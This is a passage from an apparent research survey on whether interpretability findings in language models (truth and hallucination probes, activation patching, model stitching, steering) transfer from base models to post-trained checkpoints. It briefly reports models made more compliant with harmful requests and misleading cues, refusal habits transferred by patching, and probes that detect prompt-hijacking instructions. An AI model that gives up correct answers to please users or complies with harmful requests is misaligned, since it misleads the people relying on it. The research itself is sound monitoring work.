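The gap between the refitted and frozen probes measures transfer most directly, because both are tested on the same activations. For the instruct model, this gap is 0.023, so the base model's probe does nearly as well as a linear probe refitted to the instruct model. The refitted probe also scores 0.040 higher than the base model's probe scores on the base model itself, which shows that the classes became easier to separate after post-training.

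Many studies report only the change in the frozen probe's score between source and target. That change combines the other two gaps:

frozen − source = (refitted − source) − (refitted − frozen)

For the instruct model, the frozen probe's accuracy rose by 0.040 − 0.023 = 0.017, even though the probe missed part of the available signal. A larger gain in separability could hide a serious loss in the same sum.

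The text classifier is a control for how much of each score the wording could explain. On XSTest, the base probe beat the classifier by 0.180. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probe scored 0.669 and the classifier 0.640, with overlapping confidence intervals. The probe's advantage over the classifier therefore depended heavily on the test set.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how to read the four scores together.

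| Source on source | Frozen on target | Refitted on target | Text only | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.60 | The target carries the information, largely along the source's direction |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.60 | The target carries the information, but the source's probe misses it |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | This kind of probe finds almost nothing there beyond the text |
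| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | The wording could explain all three probe scores |

These comparisons require the same test examples for every probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) scored frozen and refitted truth probes on different subsets, and therefore calls the comparison descriptive rather than paired. Changing the questions can even make transfer look better than the original result. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a frozen hallucination detector scored higher on new kinds of entity than on the scientists used to train it, but the new set may have been easier because it contained many famous athletes and musicians. If the labels come from each checkpoint's own answers, researchers also need to train and test the text classifier separately for each checkpoint.

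The checkpoints must also differ enough for transfer to be a real test. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. After distillation, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96. In the distilled Llama model, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 35 degrees, yet the frozen probe scored only 0.033 lower than the refitted one, so the angle alone would have been a poor guide to how well the probe worked.

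### Truth probes from base to instruct

The truth-probe experiment by Du and colleagues covers the first three numbers. They used the base, Tülu 3 SFT and Meta Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B. They dropped a Mistral SFT model because its probe results were no better than random guessing.

The data were short true and false statements on six subjects, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India." For each model, the direction t is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at the last token, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. The probe gives a statement with activation h the probability σ(h·t) of being true. The direction was computed from five subjects and tested on the sixth, so the probe could not succeed by memorising facts about the test subject.

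| Statements about | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06% | 94.65% | 95.91% |
| Spanish words | 97.16% | 95.18% | 98.94% |
| Inventors | 92.72% | 88.73% | 92.18% |
| Animal classes | 97.20% | 98.75% | 96.46% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02% | 96.18% | 95.13% |
| Scientific facts | 77.05% | 82.47% | 80.86% |

The table gives Llama's results. On cities, the base probe is almost 15 points more accurate on Instruct than on the base model, but on Instruct it beats Instruct's own probe by only 1.26 points. Most of the gain therefore reflects a change that helped both probes on Instruct. These are accuracies at a fixed threshold rather than AUROCs, so a general shift in scores could explain part of the gain.

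The base probe is more accurate than the native one on three of the six subjects, so native accuracy is not an upper limit. Each probe has to generalise from five subjects to a sixth, and a direction from the base model can happen to do that better. Some gaps are also small, such as the 2.29 points on animal classes, which is about four of the 164 statements. The results for the SFT model are similar, with gaps of at most 2.15 points. In Mistral, the base probe beats the native one by up to 4.72 points and is never more than 0.16 points worse.

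This is strong evidence that the truth direction persists through post-training, but Du and colleagues' probe tables have no text-only or untrained-model control. Testing on a new subject makes a vocabulary shortcut less likely, though it doesn't rule out other regularities in how the false statements were made. The prompt format is also unclear. According to the main text, the prompts began with four labelled examples, but according to the appendix, the researchers derived the direction from bare statements. Anyone repeating the work should try both formats, because a model about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" may have different activations from one that has only read a sentence.

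The probes also classify statements supplied to the model, so they test for a truth signal rather than a mechanism behind hallucination. A model can represent "The city of Kozhikode is in Italy" as false and still invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, because it has no fact about his birth to compare its answer with.

### Hallucination neurons and their origin

Gao and colleagues studied hallucinations in models' own answers. In December 2025 they reported results for six instruct models: Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, never declining.

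They then scored how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to its layer's output at each token. If h is the layer's output vector and h⁽ʲ⁾ is the part that comes from neuron j, the score is

‖h⁽ʲ⁾‖ / ‖h‖

For each answer, Gao and colleagues averaged this score separately over the tokens that stated the fact and over the remaining tokens. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish the factual tokens of wrong answers from everything else. Its L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights, pushed most of them to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights hallucination neurons.

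On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were 70.1% to 83.6% accurate, compared with 56.1% to 68.4% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also beat random neurons on general web questions and biomedical questions in every model. On questions about invented entities, the case closest to the running example, they were over 86% accurate in four models and 71.9% accurate in Gemma 3 4B, but only 43.1% accurate in Llama 3.1 8B, where random neurons reached 50.6%. The threshold may have been wrong for these questions, or the neurons may track something else in that model. Either way, the Llama classifier failed on the kind of question that a test of the entity signal would use.

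When the researchers applied these classifiers to the base models, they added "Answer:" to the prompts and stopped each model at the first line break. AUROC was above chance throughout, and above 0.86 on trivia for both Mistral models. They did not report this test for invented entities.

They also measured how far instruction tuning had changed each neuron's input and output weights. For each set of weights, they calculated one minus the cosine similarity between the base and instruct versions, then standardised the two results and averaged them. They ranked all neurons from 0 (largest change) to 1 (smallest change), so a random selection would average 0.5. The hallucination neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

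The AUROC results support part of Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the neurons emerge during pretraining. In the base models, a weighted sum of these neurons' contributions ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance, so instruction tuning can't have created all of the predictive information.

But two of the four numbers are missing for the base models. Without a refitted probe, we can't tell how much of the available signal the instruct classifier captured. There is also no random-neuron control. Random neurons were well above 50% accurate on trivia in the instruct models, so beating chance in a base model doesn't show that the selected neurons were better than random ones there. Finding out when in pretraining the signal appeared would require earlier checkpoints, such as those released for Olmo 3.

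Large output weights could also explain the weight ranks. The score favours neurons that have them, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the selected neurons could look unusually stable. Comparing them with other neurons whose weights are equally large would test this. Even if a neuron's own weights stay fixed, earlier layers can change what it receives and later layers can change how they use its output.

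Gao and colleagues intervened only on the instruct models, multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to objections and answer harmful requests. This connects the neurons to compliance in the instruct models, but their effect on compliance in the base models is untested. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a predictive signal originates in pretraining, but not yet the claim that a hallucination mechanism does.

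### The same classifier on other tasks

Vaddi and Vaddi found that average AUROC dropped from 0.783 to 0.563 between types of task, so there may not be a single signal to trace. The gap was at least 0.160 in each of their five models. The tasks covered trivia, legal holdings, the sentiment of financial news, school science, moral judgements and vulnerabilities in code. A model that misjudges the sentiment of a headline has made an error but hasn't invented a fact, so some of these classifiers probably learned to predict ordinary mistakes.

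Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects rely on structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple-choice, which could explain the result just as well. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Vaddi and Vaddi don't divide their neuron score by the size of the layer's output. Some of their test sets had as few as 26 examples.

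Transfer is better when the task remains factual question answering. Cavus and colleagues trained a classifier on trivia questions in Gemma 3 4B and obtained an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on web questions. A classifier trained on the biomedical questions scored 0.969 on biomedical questions but only 0.626 on trivia. It may have relied partly on a feature specific to the biomedical set.

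Together, these results suggest a signal shared across factual questions but not across every kind of error. Testing the base model on trivia and the reasoning model on science problems could therefore lower the AUROC by 0.2, even if every neuron works the same way in both models.

### Shortcuts, control tasks and probe capacity

A probe's high score within a single set of questions may come from a shortcut, such as answer length. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone predicted unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.712 in question answering, although it was close to useless for summaries. Their probes reached 0.858 to 0.870 on the same question-answering data, so the relevant margin is about 0.15 over length rather than 0.36 over chance.

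Probes can also memorise. A classifier trained to identify parts of speech may learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using any information about its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this with a control task, in which every distinct word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied the same procedure by giving each word in its data a random part of speech.

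For the entity signal, random labels for individual names would be a weak control if the test names are new, because memorising the training names wouldn't help. The greater danger is a property that many names share. Suppose a test has equal numbers of players and cities, and the model doesn't know 80% of the players and 20% of the cities. A probe that detects only whether a name belongs to a player would rank a random unknown name above a random known one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They would tie with probability 0.32, so

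AUROC = 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80

This looks like a good entity probe, although it can't distinguish familiar players from unfamiliar ones. A suitable control shuffles the known and unknown labels among the players, and separately among the cities. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still reach about 0.80 by detecting the type of name, so only a score above that would indicate a signal about individual entities.

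*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will help the model solve a task. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so the control shuffled labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their performance.

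The more flexible a probe is, the more it can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. The accuracy of a neural network refitted on the target checkpoint might therefore depend as much on the network's own capacity as on the checkpoint. There may be little reason to use one for hallucination. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and neural-network probes on 12 combinations of model and dataset and concluded that the signal is approximately linear.

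Low selectivity doesn't always indicate a flawed probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The authors question the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing a probe can use to predict random labels. An activation that identifies a word contains the information needed to look up that word's label, even a random one.

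Comparing selected neurons with random ones tests whether the selected neurons are special. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) predicted errors on medical questions from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer began. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.863, and a probe on 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.859. Across the four models they studied, selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. This fits Gao and colleagues' results, since their classifier for the same Llama model used only about ten neurons. Selection matters at that size, but the signal is spread widely. If random neurons perform as well as the selected set, that counts against a claim about particular neurons, but not against the claim that the layer carries the information.

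The right control therefore depends on the claim. A probe on text features tests whether the wording alone is enough to produce the separation, a probe on random neurons tests whether the chosen neurons separate the classes any better than others, and a probe on an untrained model tests whether the separation depends on the model's training.

### The case for probes

Shortcuts don't easily explain some probe results. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between models from different families, using 600 neutral sentences to align the activations. On a set of harmful requests, the transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for both a word-count classifier and a small text-embedding model. On 100 harmless prompts that contained trigger words, the text classifiers raised false alarms on 22% and 43%, and the probe raised none. Another task was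 to detect instructions meant to hijack a model. When the test prompts for this task came from a different source than the training prompts, the word-count classifier's AUROC fell to 0.59, while the probe's was 0.85.

Rathmayr and colleagues make another argument for probes. They asked four observer models directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, and the models' replies had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. Probes on the same models scored 0.88 to 0.89. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the models' replies, which is what researchers looking for an unused signal of ignorance hope to find.

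The simplest probes often transfer best, which is the best reply to the objection that probes have too much capacity. Alpman and Altun compared difference-of-means probes with others that also adjust for the variation in activations within each class. On TruthfulQA, removing the last of that adjustment lowered the AUROC on the source model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on the target from 0.81 to 0.82. The adjustment gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little, and these seem to transfer poorly. Choosing the probe with the best source score can therefore make a signal look less transferable than it is. They also cite *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) for the finding that hallucination mostly changes the average activation, which a difference of means captures directly.

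These results are hard to explain if good probes only detect keywords, but most of the results concern properties of the input. Alpman and Altun's probes did worse when the label depended on the target model's behaviour. For sycophancy, the probes predicted whether the model would change its answer to match the user's bias. A logistic probe scored 0.82 when trained on the target and 0.62 when transferred, while a difference-of-means probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the loss came from the models changing their answers on different prompts, which made the source's labels wrong for the target.

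A frozen probe should lose less accuracy between matched checkpoints than between unrelated models, but hallucination labels also depend on behaviour. A study of the entity signal should therefore report the four numbers for two labels: whether each checkpoint knows the entity, and whether it invents an answer. If the frozen probe predicts the first label but not the second, the next step is to intervene on the signal in the target and see whether its answers change.

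## Repeating causal interventions across checkpoints

A probe can show that two checkpoints carry the same information, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether both use it. A causal replication succeeds if the same intervention on the corresponding component of the target checkpoint changes the same behaviour in the same direction. Suppose that replacing a base model's activation at "Brown" with the one saved at "James" makes the model more likely to state a birth date for Wilson Brown. To replicate this, researchers would make the same replacement at the same layer and token in the instruct model.

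This design keeps each experiment within one checkpoint. Researchers can also move activations or whole layers from one checkpoint into another to see whether a difference in behaviour moves with them. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws the same distinction between ordinary patching, which runs one model on two inputs, and cross-model patching, which runs two models on the same input.

### The same intervention in each checkpoint

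Du and colleagues used the first design to ask where models store facts. They paired a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", with a true one that differed only in its subject. They saved the activations from the true statement, then ran the model on the false one and replaced a single activation with its saved counterpart. They did this for every layer and token, and each time recorded

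log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

On average across many pairs, replacements at the subject, the object and the last token changed the model's verdict the most.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.979 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. One set came from Tülu's fine-tuning data, so the result also holds for facts that the SFT model saw during post-training. Mistral's correlations were similar except for one of −0.08. In that case, the SFT model strongly favoured "TRUE" even for false statements, so the test could not locate anything.

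These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues rescaled each one to its own range and set values in the lower half of that range to zero, so the map would look the same even if every replacement worked half as well after post-training. Even after this processing, individual cells differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any model that does this task also has to connect the subject, the object and the answer, so even unrelated models might produce similar maps. Correlating Llama's map with Mistral's would show how much of the similarity comes from the task. This comparison is possible with the city statements, because both models have 32 layers and the statements follow the same token pattern in each.

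*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* used a stricter test. The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama 7B that track which object is in which box. In three fine-tuned models, they then replaced the output of each remaining head with its average and measured how much accuracy was left. The same 72 heads preserved 97% of the accuracy of a model tuned on conversations, and 88% and 89% for two models tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of heads preserved almost none. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original ones. The mechanism replicated, but testing only the original heads would have missed what fine-tuning added.

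The test also has to stay the same across checkpoints. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching results depend on how researchers disturb the input and how they score the output. For example, scoring by probability can overlook components that make the model's answer worse. A replication that changes the scoring method between checkpoints could fail for that reason alone.

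### Moving states and layers between checkpoints

In cross-checkpoint patching, one checkpoint is the donor and the other the recipient:

1. Run the donor on a prompt and save its residual stream after a chosen layer.
2. Run the recipient on exactly the same prompt, up to the same layer.
3. Replace the recipient's vectors at some of the tokens with the donor's.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and record the answer.

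Model stitching swaps layers instead. A stitched model might use layers 1 to 8 from the base model and layers 9 to 32 from the SFT model, with the residual stream passing between them unchanged. This is equivalent to patching every token after layer 8, so the two methods are not independent tests.

Both methods need the two checkpoints to represent information in compatible ways. Matched checkpoints usually do, because they started from the same weights, but researchers should check. Laubrock found that stitched versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 still predicted ordinary text well. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* took the output of the arithmetic models' answer-fetching heads and inserted it into Llama 7B, which raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 66% to roughly the arithmetic models' 82%.

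The result of a patch is easiest to read as the share of the difference between the checkpoints that it transferred:

share = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

A share of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a share of 1 means that the recipient reached the donor's level. In one of Laubrock's experiments, Apertus judged whether a person or an AI had written a textbook summary. The base model had a d' of +0.43 and the SFT model −0.04. When the SFT model received the base model's layer 16 states for the tokens after the text, its d' rose to +0.41:

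(0.41 + 0.04) / (0.43 + 0.04) = 0.45/0.47 = 96%

When it received the base model's states for the text itself, its d' was −0.11, which gives a share of −0.07/0.47, or −15%. This small move away from the base model is probably noise. Dividing by a small difference makes such changes look large, so a study should report the original scores beside the shares.

### Why the direction of the exchange matters

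Moving states from a tuned model into an untuned one tests whether those states are sufficient for the new behaviour, and moving states the other way tests whether the tuned model relies on the states that were replaced. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) reports both tests on 12 behaviours trained into three instruct models. The states exchanged were the keys and values, which are the stored vectors that attention uses to draw on earlier tokens.

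Habits such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests mostly passed both tests. The untuned model adopted the habit when it used the tuned model's stored vectors, and the tuned model largely lost the habit when it used the untuned model's vectors. Skills such as converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation mostly failed both tests, so they seem to depend on the tuned weights while the model writes its answer. In Llama, a habit of reasoning step by step passed only the first test, so the tuned model's stored vectors were enough to produce the habit, but the tuned model didn't need them to keep it.

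The refusal result is encouraging for the entity signal because it suggests that learned declining can depend on how the model processes the prompt. However, Loos and Eberle trained the models to decline using small additions to the weights. The models appeared to rely less on the stored vectors after full fine-tuning or training at higher learning rates, which is closer to how developers make an instruct model.

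Du and colleagues saved activations from one checkpoint as it processed a true statement, then inserted them into the other checkpoint as it processed the false counterpart. The intervention transferred from base to post-trained models, but often not in the other direction. They show the results only in heat maps, without summary statistics, so the size of the asymmetry is hard to judge. If they had tested only transfer from base to post-trained models, they could have concluded that post-training left the representation of facts unchanged.

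### Does post-training change what a model represents or how it answers?

In November 2026, Laubrock combined probes, stitching and patching to answer this question for six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The evidence is in the prompt and the model has nothing to recall, so the task does not test hallucination, but this makes it easier to establish whether the model represents the evidence.

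Laubrock scored each answer by how much more probability the model gave to "AI" than to "human", and calculated d' from those scores. A negative d' means that the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias towards "human" could not produce a negative d', because it would shift all the scores together.

Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d' of 1.35 for chat messages cut to 25 words and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple word counts also separated them well, so the cues were quite ordinary. Yet the models' answers were often close to chance or below it. On the same plain prompt, post-training lowered the answers' d' in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average, but only 8 of the comparisons showed a fall with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried. On the textbook summaries, the fall in Apertus and OLMo 2 came during SFT, and later stages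 changed little.

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on the base models separated true from false statements perfectly, but several of these models' answers did not. SFT raised the answers' d' from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure, in Apertus. The base versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 already answered perfectly.

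In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on ordinary statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d' = −1.28 and −1.43). It apparently responded to whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". The models' answers may have relied on the same cue, but Laubrock did not test this statement by statement.

If post-training changes only how a model uses information, a probe from one checkpoint should keep working on the text's tokens but do worse where the model forms its answer. Laubrock tested this on the authorship task by applying probes from the base model to the final model and vice versa. The average drop in d' was at most 0.15 at any depth on the text's tokens, but it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network at the last token of the prompt.

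Most probes on newspaper articles and textbook summaries were already at the highest measurable d', which could hide a loss, so the result for the text is weaker than it looks. The chat messages left more room to detect a loss, and the largest one there was 0.16. In some models, the information at the last token also became harder to decode, even with refitted probes, so post-training did more there than redirect an intact signal.

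The overall pattern fits a readout change, in which the model still represents a signal as before but uses it differently to form its answer. The use of the entity signal could change in the same way. An instruct model might represent Wilson Brown as unknown, as the base model does, but have learned to answer anyway.

### Where the change is located

Laubrock stitched together layers from the Apertus base and SFT models and found that the difference came from the early layers, although "readout" might suggest the last few. With the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d' on the textbook summaries was +0.59, at least as good as the base model's +0.43. With the first 8 from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, d' was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the difference built up over roughly the first 14 layers. For negated statements, the improvement depended mainly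 on layers 9 to 16.

Patching then showed which tokens carried the difference. On the textbook summaries, swapping the states of the text's tokens from layer 14 onwards had no effect in either model. Swapping the states of the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred much or all of the difference. Attention moves information from the text to these later tokens in every layer, so a change in the early layers can alter what they receive.

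In some cases the representation of the text itself had changed. In Apertus, moving the text's states from the SFT model into the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22% to 46% of the difference between the two models. In OLMo 2, it transferred none of the difference at any layer. OLMo 2 was the clearest exception for negated statements, and the table shows the share of the improvement that its base model gained from the SFT model's states.

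| Patched layer | States of the statement | States after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, replacing only the statement's states repaired most of the base model's errors, even though all the layers above still came from the base model. Those layers could evidently use the correct representation once they received it. By layer 16, the tokens after the statement carried almost all of the difference, and from layer 20 on, replacing the statement's states transferred none of it.

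In this prompt the question came before the statement, so SFT might have changed only how the model processes a statement that follows a question. Laubrock therefore put the statement first. The statement's states still transferred 75% of the improvement at layer 12, which means SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represents negation itself. In three other models, the maximum transfer from the statement's states ranged from 19% to 45%.

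If Laubrock had patched OLMo 2 only at layer 20 or above, the result would have looked like a pure readout change. Later tokens already contain information from earlier ones, so patching them shows where the difference is at that layer but not where it began. For the entity signal, researchers would need to patch the name and the tokens after it separately, at many layers. If patching in the instruct model's state at "Brown" makes the base model decline to answer, the representation of the name has probably changed. If, at every layer, only the states after the name have this effect, a readout change is more likely.

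### Training a new readout

Laubrock also tested whether training data can set the readout's direction. The SFT data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false, but a keyword search found no requests to judge whether a text was AI-written. The first task improved and the second declined, which fits the difference in training data but could be a coincidence.

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgements about news articles. The judgements' labels were correct in one condition, followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI in another, and were random in a third. The table gives the average d' of the answers over three training runs.

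| Test texts | No judgements added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like the training set | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved judgements of news and textbook texts but made judgements of chat messages worse than chance. The stereotype helped on textbook summaries, the only set where AI texts were more formal. Adding the same number of unrelated judgements had little effect on the three other sets of texts, so practice at judging texts does not explain the gains.

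The chat result is the most informative because the model still represented who had written the messages. Probes refitted on the messages had a d' of 1.32 in the model trained on correct labels, compared with 1.42 in the base model. Laubrock suspected that the model had learned to rely on features of AI-written news that mean the opposite in chat messages, and tested this by scoring each message with a probe trained on news in the base model. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. Word-count classifiers trained on the same news predicted the answers less well. Fine-tuning apparently taught the models to use a signal that the base model already represented.

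Random labels also made frozen probes less accurate at the last token, although the answers changed little. A drop in a frozen probe's accuracy at that token therefore does not show that the model's judgement has changed.

The experiment shows that about 2,000 examples can redirect a readout, but not that the official SFT worked this way. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official SFT model. This fine-tuning used only about 2% of the official data and trained small additions to the weights instead of updating all the weights.

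### Exchanging only the attention patterns

Residual-stream patches transfer everything a checkpoint has computed at a token, but a narrower exchange can test a more specific explanation. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models give up correct answers when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B". They found that the cue raised the probability of the wrong option more in the final RLVR checkpoint than in the DPO checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

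They then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They did this in six middle layers and left all other computations alone. For cues that suggested an answer, the exchange transferred 61% to 73% of the difference in Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, in both directions. Without a cue, the models still answered correctly.

Without controls, such a result can seem more specific than it is. Gupta and colleagues required in advance that the six layers transfer more than twice as much as any control set. The Tülu result did not meet this criterion, because random sets that included layer 17 transferred 63% to 74%. That layer contains an attention head that passes on much of the cue's effect. In a second round that excluded layer 17, all 20 random sets in each family stayed below 30%. The six layers carry much of the difference,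 but in Tülu it can also act through layer 17.

The heads involved seem to exist before post-training. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it followed cues. A copied head still receives its input from the tuned model's other layers, so this shows only that the difference between the models does not lie in those weights. Fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, made it follow cues in the chat format. Hallucination could arise as a similar side effect if a model learns to override its signal of ignorance from data that never mention an unknown person.

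### Problems with hybrid models

A patched or stitched model is a hybrid that no developer trained, and it can behave unlike either of the models it combines. When the Apertus base model received the SFT model's layer 16 states after the text, its d' fell from +0.43 to −0.42, below the SFT model's own score of −0.04. That drop is 181% of the difference between the two models, so the patch did more than transfer that difference.

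To test whether stitching simply disrupts models, Laubrock repeated it on statements about varied facts, which the base and SFT models judged about equally well. The hybrids stayed within 0.08 d' of their parents' range. But on the textbook summaries, 10 of 36 hybrids fell reliably outside their parents' range, by up to 0.46 d'.

This control rules out general damage, but it is a weak match for the authorship task. The models judged the facts with a d' of about 1.4 to 1.8 but judged authorship near chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A better control would be another near-chance judgement that post-training barely changed. Laubrock did not run one, but a candidate from the same study is detecting fake hotel reviews, where OLMo 2's d' was 0.16 in the base model and 0.20 after SFT. If stitching moved those scores as much as the authorship scores, the authorship results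 would be less convincing. The results for negated statements are less open to this objection because SFT changed those scores by several units of d'.

Hybrids can also stop producing sensible answers. Each inserted state comes from a real run, so it is more natural than random noise, but the combination may never occur in either model. In Loos and Eberle's experiments on converting requests into structured commands, giving the tuned models the untuned model's stored vectors throughout caused repetition loops in 17% to 41% of answers. Those failures are not evidence that the tuned model relied on its own vectors. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this mistake in patches between two prompts by counting an answer as changed only if the permitted answers keep at least 30% of the probability. In a test of the entity signal, a patched model that stops inventing birth dates should still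 give correct ones for people it knows.

Backup components can cause the opposite error, making a mechanism seem not to transfer when it does. If several heads have the same function, removing one may change nothing. Post-training could add such backups, and the additional heads in the arithmetic models had the same functions as the original ones. Ablating a head might then reduce refusals in the base model but have no effect in the instruct model, even if that head still works exactly as before.

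Researchers can detect backups by testing a component after removing others that could replace it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* used this approach to decide which heads belonged in Llama's circuit, reducing an initial set of 90 to 72. In a replication, researchers could search the target checkpoint for heads with the same function as the original head, then remove them all together. If refusals fall only when all of these heads are removed, the original mechanism may have survived alongside new backups.

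## Steering with a direction taken from another checkpoint

Steering can test a much narrower claim than patching because it adds only a direction, while patching moves a complete state from one run to another. For example, researchers can compute the direction from known to unknown names in the base model, add it to the instruct model's activations and count how often the instruct model declines to answer. They need other runs for comparison to interpret that count.

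### What to compare the result with

Steering efficacy compares the effect of a transferred direction with three references: the target checkpoint without steering, the target steered with its own direction, and the target steered with random directions of the same length. The first two set the scale:

efficacy = (transferred − none) / (native − none)

Suppose an instruct model declines 30% of questions about invented players without steering, 80% when steered with its own direction, and 70% when steered with the base model's. The efficacy is (70 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.8.

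*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used this scale for vectors trained to improve mathematics scores. Vectors from the base model had an efficacy of 0.94 in Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.55 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Vectors from Qwen's specialised mathematics model had an efficacy of −0.34 in the 7B instruct model, meaning they lowered that model's scores.

Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between the SFT and base activations of Llama 3.1 8B and added it to the base model at layer 12. The rate at which the model followed misleading cues rose from 0.18 to 0.87, while adding a random direction as a control left it at 0.18. Random perturbations can change a model's behavior, however. When Ward and colleagues added random noise to a reasoning model, it wrote "Wait" noticeably more often.

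One or two random directions are too few for a control. A direction with no special effect would beat all ten random ones by chance once in 11 experiments, and all 100 random ones once in 101. The kind of random direction matters too. Ferrando and colleagues used random latents from the same autoencoder, which is probably a harder test than using directions made of random numbers, because a model's activations vary along those latents.

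### Strength and damage

Efficacy at a single strength can be misleading. Suppose the share of questions a model declines follows

R(α) = α⁴ / (α⁴ + m⁴)

where α is the steering strength and m is the strength that produces half the maximum effect. If m is 2 for the native direction and 4 for the transferred one, then at a strength of 2 the model declines 50% of questions with the first and 6% with the second, an efficacy of 0.12. At a strength of 8 the figures are nearly 100% and 94%, and the efficacy is 0.94. The transferred direction can do almost everything the native one does, but it needs twice the strength.

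Researchers should plot the whole dose-response curve for each direction. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares the midpoints of fitted curves only when both lie below the strength at which the real direction stops outperforming random ones.

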